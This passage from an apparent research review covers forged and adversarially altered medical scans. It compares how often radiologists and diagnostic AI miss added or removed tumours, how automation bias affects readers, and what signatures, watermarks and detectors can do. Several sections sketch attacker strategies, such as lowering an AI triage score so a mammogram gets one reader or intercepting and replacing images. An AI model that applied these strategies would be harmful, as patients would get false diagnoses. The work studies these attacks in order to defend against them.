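Before the warning, added tumours misled the radiologists in the CT-GAN study slightly more often than removed ones, but removed tumours did so more often afterwards. Even after the warning, the radiologists showed no sign that they could see where a tumour had been.

In the Pittsburgh study, readers detected removals almost as often as additions on the larger images, probably because the generators had redrawn the whole breast and could leave traces anywhere. But on the smaller images, both readers who took part found removals much harder to detect than additions, so redrawing the whole image doesn't always make the two equally easy to notice.

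Becker and colleagues thought the lesions their network added looked more realistic than its removals. This need not conflict with the CT-GAN results, because readers can miss a clumsy removal if they have no reason to look at that spot. The comparison was also the team's impression, and they did not report readers' detection rates separately for additions and removals.

The claim that removals are harder to notice is plausible but rests on very few readings. Of the studies in the table, only the CT-GAN trial tested small, local removals, and none tested removal on chest X-rays.

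### Image resolution

Higher resolution made fakes easier to spot in the Zurich study and harder in the Pittsburgh study, but the two studies tested different ranges. Even the lower-resolution images in the Pittsburgh study, at 1024 × 832 pixels, had about four times as many pixels as the higher-resolution images in the Zurich study.

Higher resolution may help readers spot images from a poor generator by giving them more detail to check, but it may also let a good generator produce more convincing tissue. The Zurich network was trained on few mammograms and left a checkerboard pattern, while the Pittsburgh team had more than six times as many and probably avoided the pattern.

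The Zurich part of the explanation is fairly solid because the artifacts were visible and have a known cause, although the readers had learned what to look for before they saw the larger images. The Pittsburgh part is weak because only two people read both sizes. If "unsure" about a real image counts as a false alarm, Reader 1's score for telling fake from real fell from 54 on the smaller images to 23 on the larger ones, and Reader 2's fell from 23 to 16. But Reader 2 detected a higher share of the fakes in the larger images, and that score fell only because of more false alarms.

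Neither team varied resolution alone. A better test would generate fakes at full size, then show some readers the full-size images and others shrunken copies. Any difference between the groups would then reflect what readers can see rather than how well the generator performed at each size.

### Whether doctors and AI fail on the same images

A human reviewer adds most when they catch the fakes that fool the AI. The CT-GAN study is the best evidence on this because its radiologists and screening AI diagnosed the same scans. On scans with added tumours, the AI was always wrong and the radiologists nearly always were, so their errors overlapped almost completely.

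Of the 30 scans with removed tumours, the AI and the most experienced radiologist each misjudged 26. The published totals do not show whether they were right about the same four. But with error rates this high, most of their errors had to overlap, because even if they were right about entirely different scans, both would have misjudged the other 22.

Mangaokar and colleagues showed doctors only fakes that had already fooled a classifier, so they only partly answer the question. They also fooled classifiers with fake signs of fluid around the lungs (95.7% of images) and diabetic eye disease (100%), but no doctors took part in those tests.

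In Pittsburgh, the AI diagnosed cancer while the readers judged whether images were real. The AI was wrong about 69% of the fakes, and the readers failed to identify 54% on average. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 37% of fakes would get past both. The correct calculation is:

share that gets past both = share that fools the AI × share of those fakes that the reader misses

Readers missed 54% of all the fakes. Their miss rate among the fakes that fooled the AI would be the same only if fooling the AI made a fake neither more nor less likely to fool a reader.

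Independence is doubtful because a well-made fake may be harder for both. Suppose half the fakes are good and half are poor:

| Invented example | Fools the AI | Reader misses it | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fakes | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Poor fakes | 43% | 18% | 7.7% |
| All fakes | 69% | 54% | 47% |

The overall error rates match Pittsburgh's, but 47% of the fakes fool both the AI and the reader, not 37%, even though the errors are independent within each row. The share could also be below 37% if the network had to make heavy changes to fool the AI, since those changes might leave more traces for a reader to find. With error rates of 69% and 54%, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

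Zhou and colleagues may already have the data to narrow this down. Some of the images in their main reading sessions came from the same test set they used for the AI. They could run the AI on every image the readers saw and count how many fakes fooled the AI, the reader, or both. But a reader who misses a fake may still make the right diagnosis, so the count would measure how often readers notice fakes rather than how often patients are harmed.

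Whether voting improves radiologists' accuracy depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, individual radiologists were about 80% accurate at labelling, but voting raised this to 96.7%, so they must often have made different mistakes. In Wu's study, a majority vote caught fewer fakes than the average radiologist did alone, because the same convincing tumours fooled most of them.

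Doctors also agree far more about diagnoses than about which images are fake. Mangaokar's doctors had an agreement score of 0.62 when diagnosing real X-rays but only 0.02, about chance level, when labelling images as real or fake. Agreement among Wang's radiologists was 0.31 on fakes made from text alone and 0.13 on those based on a real X-ray. Low agreement may not mean that a second opinion would help, because people who are guessing also disagree.

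### How rare fakes change what an alarm means

Reader 4, the most accurate in Pittsburgh, detected 71% of the fakes before training and called 6% of the real images fake. If p is the share of images that are fake, then:

share of alarms that are right = 0.71p / (0.71p + 0.06(1 − p))

The table applies this to a million images.

| Share of images that are fake | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
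|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 355,000 | 30,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,100 | 59,400 | About 1 in 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 710 | 59,940 | About 1 in 85 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 59,994 | About 1 in 850 |

The reader is equally skilled in every row, but the chance that an alarm is right falls from near certainty in the laboratory to almost zero when fakes are rare. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common forged scans are. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own study, in which 80% of the images were fake and 96% of the radiologists' alarms were right.

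The false alarm rate may also change outside the laboratory. When Reader 4 read 100 images without knowing that all of them were real, the rate was 40%. At that rate, if one image in 10,000 were fake, only about 1 alarm in 5,600 would be correct.

For half of Reader 4's alarms to be right, the reader could mislabel no more than about one in 14,000 real images as fake. The Pittsburgh study could not have shown that any reader was this reliable, because its main sessions had only 215 and 223 real images. Even a reader who raised no false alarms in 215 real images could have an underlying false-alarm rate of more than 1%.

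### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Targets are also rare in cancer screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

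*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital.

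The two settings differed in the number of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Even so, the result fits a larger body of research. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but not reliably worse at telling targets from everything else. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

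Not every study finds that readers miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

If the same holds for fakes, radiologists in a hospital would raise fewer false alarms than in these studies but also catch fewer fakes. If Reader 4 became cautious enough to call only 0.1% of real images fake, the share of fakes detected would fall from 71% to about 16%, on a standard model in which suspicion levels for real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width. Even then, if one image in 10,000 were fake, only about 1 alarm in 62 would be correct.

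Radiologists might not become more cautious, however. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people sorting images into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as it becomes rare. This might help explain why some Pittsburgh readers called so many images fake in a session that contained no fakes. Radiologists would seldom learn whether their suspicions were correct, so a warning could leave some too trusting and others too suspicious.

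In all this research, people also knew what they were looking for. Radiologists who haven't been warned would be looking for disease rather than forgery, and would probably miss even more forgeries.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

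### A study that could settle the question

The most informative study would put altered scans into ordinary hospital work, as Evans and colleagues did with cases of cancer. They gave each inserted case a fictitious name and patient history, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists had agreed to be in a study, so researchers using altered scans could also get consent for test cases without revealing that some would be forged.

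Each case should include clinical notes, every image from the examination and any earlier scans. Some radiologists would see the altered version and others the original, so that the difficulty of a case would not be mistaken for the quality of the forgery. The fakes should include both added and removed tumours, and the team should not select them based on whether they fool an AI.

The radiologists would diagnose half of the cases with an AI's result on screen and half without it. Comparing the two halves would show whether a wrong result from the AI makes them more likely to make the same mistake. The AI should process every case, even when its result is hidden, so that the team can count how often it and the radiologist are wrong about the same scan.

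The team would record each diagnosis and any action the radiologist took, such as ordering another scan or questioning where the file came from. They would wait until the end to ask whether anything had seemed unusual, and then whether any image had looked fake. Once a radiologist had noticed one fake, the team would no longer count that radiologist's later cases as unwarned.

Such a study would have to be large. Based on the figures from Evans and colleagues, their clinic read roughly 7,000 ordinary examinations in nine months. If one examination in 1,000 were fake, a study with 200 fakes would need 200,000 examinations, about as many as 29 such clinics would read in nine months. Norway's national breast screening programme handles slightly more than 200,000 a year. If half the fakes had a tumour added and half had one removed, the team could estimate how often radiologists detect each kind,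 and the real examinations would finally give a precise false alarm rate.

Afterwards, two new groups of radiologists could read the same cases in a laboratory, with half of the cases fake. Only one group would be warned. Comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of the warning. Comparing the unwarned group with the clinic would show roughly how much the rarity of fakes matters, although people may behave differently in a laboratory.

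The hospital would need to keep every altered scan out of real patients' records. Evans and colleagues did not tell radiologists that a case was a test unless they tried to file a final abnormal report. If tumours had been removed from the scans, radiologists would report most of them as normal, so the system would have to intercept normal reports too.

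## What human review adds when the AI has been fooled

How much a doctor can add depends on what the attacker changed. Invisible noise misleads only the AI, so the scan still shows the patient's true condition and a doctor can diagnose it correctly. If the attacker edits a lesion, the doctor and the AI get the same false evidence, and in the CT-GAN study they made almost the same mistakes. Even when the scan is accurate, the doctor has to trust their own reading over the AI's. In mammography studies, radiologists often followed wrong AI suggestions, although these were ordinary or invented errors, not the results of attacks.

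### When the attack misleads only the AI

Zhou and colleagues think an expert could easily catch a noise attack, because the AI's answer would not match the image. Mangaokar and colleagues go further and consider such attacks ineffective as long as radiologists look at the images. Neither team tested this argument.

Human review can correct a fooled AI only if the doctor reads the scan, can tell what it shows, and trusts that reading over the AI's.

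Sometimes no doctor reads the scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-reading algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician. They also expect insurers to require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. A dishonest clinic could then add noise to a healthy patient's scan, and the only doctor who looks at it might be the one committing the fraud.

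An attacker could also choose patients with borderline scans, so that a doctor cannot tell that the AI is wrong. Finlayson and colleagues note that AI is likely to be most valuable in these cases.

A doctor who sees the mismatch learns that the AI is wrong, but not that anyone has attacked it. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's unintentional errors from manipulated diagnostic evidence. Invisible noise falls between the two, because someone has manipulated the file but the doctor sees what looks like an ordinary AI error, and such errors are common, as the Pittsburgh AI's results on unaltered mammograms showed. A doctor who overrules the AI protects that patient but has little reason to report tampering, so the attacker can continue.

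Doctors who dismissed every AI answer that did not fit their own reading would also miss abnormalities that the AI had correctly marked. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 44-year-old woman whose mammogram a radiologist read as normal on a busy day. Software later marked an asymmetry with tiny calcium deposits, visible in only one of the two views.

### Invented AI errors, 2023

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect whether doctors trust their own reading over the AI's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps determine the patient's next steps. Beside each image, they saw a category they believed an AI had suggested.

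The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced reader chose the right category about twice, and a very experienced one five or six times. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped here, although it did not reliably help radiologists recognise fake images.

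The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, which probably raised the readers' accuracy above their unaided accuracy. A wrong category is also not always a wrong diagnosis, since neighbouring categories can describe similar levels of suspicion.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Its errors in 12 of 40 cases might have made readers warier than a reliable product would, but its ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them less cautious.

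Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category. Noise that makes an AI report cancer in a healthy breast would also make the suggested category too high, so these readers might well order needless tests.

A later experiment with trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a smaller effect. Residents chose the right management for breast imaging cases 84.0% of the time when a chatbot's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong. The decline came from early-stage residents, while advanced residents did about as well with either.

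Dratsch told RSNA that showing the AI's confidence could reduce automation bias. This may work for ordinary errors, which often come with low confidence, but it is less promising against an attacker, who can keep adjusting the noise until the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Showing that confidence would then make the wrong answer more persuasive.

### Real AI errors and eye movements, 2026

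Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial AI product. Their pilot study had ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with AI, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100.

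The team deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something. The AI was right about the other 32.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share found | 71% (10 of 14) | 39% (5 or 6 of 14) |
| Healthy women the AI marked: share cleared | 21% (3 of 14) | 39% (5 or 6 of 14) |

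The first row comes closest to a noise attack that hides a cancer from the AI. The cancers were in the images, and the readers had found most of them on their own. When the AI did not mark them, the median reader missed more than half. According to the mismatch argument, a doctor will notice such an error, but here doctors often did not.

The drop may not be the same size in an attack. Cancers that an AI misses on its own are probably faint, but an attacker could make it miss an obvious one, which readers would be more likely to see.

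The second row looks more encouraging, because readers cleared more healthy women when the AI wrongly marked them. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, concluded in an editorial that experienced readers had judged the false alarms well. But the readers may have been following the AI rather than overruling it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose three AI marks scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. They may have found the low scores reassuring, in which case noise that pushed the score to 95 could have the opposite effect.

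Both rows would also look like this if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The study can't rule this out, because all the readers read without AI first and no comparison group read the cases twice without it. But the drop for missed cancers is large enough that the AI probably caused much of it.

In the eye-tracking data for cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their pauses were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the team's own abstract reports them for the false alarms.) Taib and colleagues, as quoted by Hall, infer that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right place.

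That is plausible but can hardly be the whole explanation. The difference in the first measure comes to less than one pause over 25 seconds. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because it wasn't marked. Telling doctors to search more thoroughly would not correct that kind of error.

Marks also affect where people look and for how long. The median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. An attacker might exploit this by making the AI mark healthy tissue and leave the cancer unmarked, though these studies did not test this.

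Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. This would reveal a drop in accuracy after a software update, but probably not an attack on individual patients' scans, because the AI would still work normally on the test set.

### Reading before or after the AI's answer

One possible remedy is for doctors to reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested the effect of reading order, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, then with it, and finally with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced its answer. At least a month passed between sessions.

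The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists saw the AI's answer before giving their own in half of the readings with a shifted recommendation, and after giving an initial reading in the other half.

| | AI's answer first | Radiologist's reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer, AI alone | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
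| Followed the wrong answer, AI with heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Reading the images first made almost no difference. The right-hand column shows cases that the radiologists had judged correctly before changing their minds. Some of the 180 first readings were presumably wrong already, so the radiologists probably abandoned more than 34% of the correct ones.

Pesapane nevertheless recommends that radiologists read the image before seeing the AI's answer. The opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The trial gives little support for that claim, but reading first has another advantage if the department saves the first reading. Someone could later notice and investigate a run of cases in which radiologists saw cancer and then deferred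 to the AI. If radiologists see the AI's answer first, they may never disagree with it, and any disagreement leaves no record.

The heatmaps appear to have halved the errors, but the radiologists always used them in the last session, after reading the same examinations twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The AI display in Dratsch's experiment also included a heatmap, but readers still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

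How useful a heatmap is against an attack should depend on how the image was manipulated. If noise makes the AI report cancer in a healthy breast, a heatmap over ordinary tissue could help the doctor see that nothing is there. If the attacker has inserted a tumour, the heatmap would highlight it and seem to confirm that it is real.

The study had only six readers, half the examinations showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be. The study's percentages therefore do not estimate how often radiologists follow wrong AI advice in practice. The comparison between the two reading orders is more useful because both orders were tested under these same conditions.

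### When AI decides how many people read a scan

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. AI can reduce that work by selecting the mammograms that need only one reader. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this kind of screening or to standard double reading without AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas in the higher-scoring examinations.

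Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could be chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

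The trial did not involve attacks, so applying its results to them is inference. The AI's score determines how much human attention a mammogram receives, so an attacker who lowers the score can remove a reader as well as mislead the AI. This would matter for most cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Nearly all of those women would normally get two readers under the Swedish rule. Noise that turned a 10 into a 9 would leave them with one, and a low enough score would also remove the AI's marks.

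Figures from Taib's pilot give a rough idea of why losing the second reader and being misled by the AI are worse together. Without AI, the median reader missed 29% of the cancers. Two such readers would both miss between 8%, if their errors were independent, and 29%, if they always missed the same ones. A single reader with an AI that flagged nothing missed 61%. The cancers were chosen because an AI had missed them, so all these rates would be lower for an obvious tumour.

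An attack in the other direction would do less damage. If noise raises a healthy woman's score to 10, a second reader examines her images and can see that the breast is healthy.

The second reader offers much less protection if the attacker has edited the image. If the attacker inserts a tumour, the AI would probably give the mammogram a high score, so two readers would review it, but both would see the same false tumour. If the attacker removes a tumour, the score would probably be low, and the only reader would see a clean mammogram.

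A different workflow keeps the human readings independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything. If noise hid a cancer from this AI, the patient would lose only the third reader, and the two radiologists would read as well as they normally do. The mismatch argument is strongest here, because the doctors have formed their judgement before the AI can influence it. However, two radiologists must still read every mammogram, and removing the second reading is a large part of the appeal of AI in screening.

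### Earlier scans, symptoms, repeat scans and biopsies

Doctors rarely rely on one image alone. But the clinical notes and earlier scans that could expose an image of somebody else's body are less help against an edit to one part of the patient's real scan. The reader studies did not test this, but the nature of each check suggests what it could reveal:

| Check | If the attacker added a tumour | If the attacker removed a tumour |
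|---|---|---|
| Earlier scans | Show no tumour, just as they would before a real new cancer | Expose the removal only if the tumour was already visible |
| Symptoms | Their absence proves little, since early cancer often causes none | A lump or a persistent cough may lead to more tests |
| Repeat scan | Shows no tumour | Shows the tumour, but a clean result gives little reason to order one |
| Biopsy | Finds no cancer | Does not happen, because there is nothing to sample |

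Further tests therefore protect patients whose scans show false tumours much better than those whose real tumours have been erased from the scan, especially in screening, where most people have no symptoms.

Software that recognises patients from their scans could stop someone from submitting another patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that it wouldn't prevent someone from adding noise, which leaves the anatomy unchanged. It would probably also miss small edits such as those made by CT-GAN.

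A repeat scan is a strong check only if the attacker can't alter it too. Mangaokar and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts each image, replaces it and deletes the original before anyone sees it. Such an attacker could do the same at the next visit. A scan at another hospital, or one that the doctor views directly on the scanner, would be harder to reach.

A biopsy examines the tissue itself, so altering the scan cannot change what the laboratory finds. But a biopsy comes late and carries risks. In *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, Chingarande (2026) imagines a radiologist who finds a 12 mm nodule on the chest X-ray of a 58-year-old with a cough. The patient has a biopsy, with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung, and the result is negative. Weeks later, investigators discover that intruders had planted 47 synthetic images in the hospital's archive.

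In this story the biopsy corrects the diagnosis but does not expose the forgery, which the hospital discovers only through a security review. A real doctor might assume that the needle had missed a small tumour and order another biopsy. The imagined radiologist also recommended a CT scan. If the patient had received it before the biopsy and nobody had tampered with it, the scan would have shown no nodule.

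Chingarande argues that doctors can be sceptical about what an image means while still assuming that it is a real image of their patient. They cannot question the authenticity of every scan without systems that verify it for them, and under time pressure they will skip any check outside the normal workflow. Responsibility should therefore fall mainly on institutions.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets software detect tampering without anyone having to notice it. When the scanner creates an image, it calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs that code with a secret key. The radiologist's viewing software recalculates the code and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. Changing even a single pixel changes the code, so the check fails.

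This detects invisible noise, inserted tumours and removed tumours equally well, which no human reader can do. It also raises no false alarms about unusual anatomy or poor image quality, because it does not judge how the image looks.

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it, but not that the scan was genuine at that moment. Malware inside the scanner could alter an image before the scanner signs it. A clinic trying to defraud an insurer might control both the scanner and the key, and could sign its own fakes. RSNA reports a recommendation to link each signature to the technologist who took the image, which would at least identify whom to question.

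When a hospital compresses or resizes an image, the original signature no longer matches, so the software making the change has to sign the new version. Hospitals also hold years of unsigned scans and receive more from elsewhere. As long as many genuine images lack a signature, an attacker can delete the signature from an altered image without raising suspicion.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for signatures, but hospitals were hardly using it in 2019. In March 2026, RSNA was still describing automatic signatures as a recommended solution. Finlayson and colleagues explain that such changes take so long because hospital software is expensive to update and systems from different suppliers share no universal way of verifying data. In 2013, most US hospitals still classified diseases with a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement had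 come out in 1990. Switching cost major health centres up to $20 million each.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. RSNA lists invisible watermarks that carry ownership or identity data among the recommended protections. Because the signal is spread through the image, damage to it can also show where someone altered the image, whereas an ordinary signature shows only that the file has changed.

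A watermark has to be sturdy or fragile, depending on its purpose. *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (Solaiyappan and Wen, 2021) describes schemes that researchers tested against added noise and filtering. A mark that survives these is good for proving where an image came from, but it might also survive a small edit to one lung without revealing it. A fragile mark, which breaks at the slightest change, would reveal the edit but would also break during harmless processing.

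Watermarking also alters the image slightly, which is a drawback when doctors are looking for faint signs of disease. Like signatures, watermarks need special hardware or software to add them before the image leaves the scanner, so they cannot help with scans that never had one.

Some AI image generators add their own watermarks to show that an image is synthetic. These help only when the forger uses such a generator and leaves the watermark in place, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a scan is real.

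### Automated tamper detectors

Detectors look for traces of editing in the image itself, so hospitals could use them on old scans and scans from elsewhere. They give an estimate, whereas checking a signature gives a definite match or mismatch. Solaiyappan and Wen trained eight algorithms to recognise CT-GAN's edits and report near-perfect accuracy for both added and removed tumours.

The collection contained 2,278 untouched images but only 41 with added tumours and 65 with removed ones. On whole slices, the five deep learning models were 43% to 61% accurate at detecting added tumours, about the level of guessing. Cropping the images around the tumour raised accuracy to between 63% and 71%. It reached 95% to 99% only after the team added flipped, shifted and rotated copies of the images. If versions of the same image ended up in both the training and test sets, the models may partly have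 recognised images from their training.

The cropping also relied on knowing where the tumour was. A radiologist can point to an added tumour, but Solaiyappan and Wen acknowledge that nobody in a hospital would know where to crop for a removed one.

All the fakes came from one generator, so the results do not show whether the detectors would catch fakes from another. They might not, since most of the fakes in the Jekyll study evaded the detector after Mangaokar and colleagues retrained the generator. Detectors made for ordinary photographs may not work on CT scans either. Some check for the noise pattern of a particular camera, but a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise.

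If fakes were rare, a detector would produce mostly false alarms, as would a suspicious radiologist. Staff would therefore need a quick way to check each alarm, such as comparing the file with a copy still on the scanner. A digital signature would automate this comparison. Baydili and colleagues regard detection and records of an image's origin as complementary, but found limited evidence of how well such safeguards work outside the laboratory.
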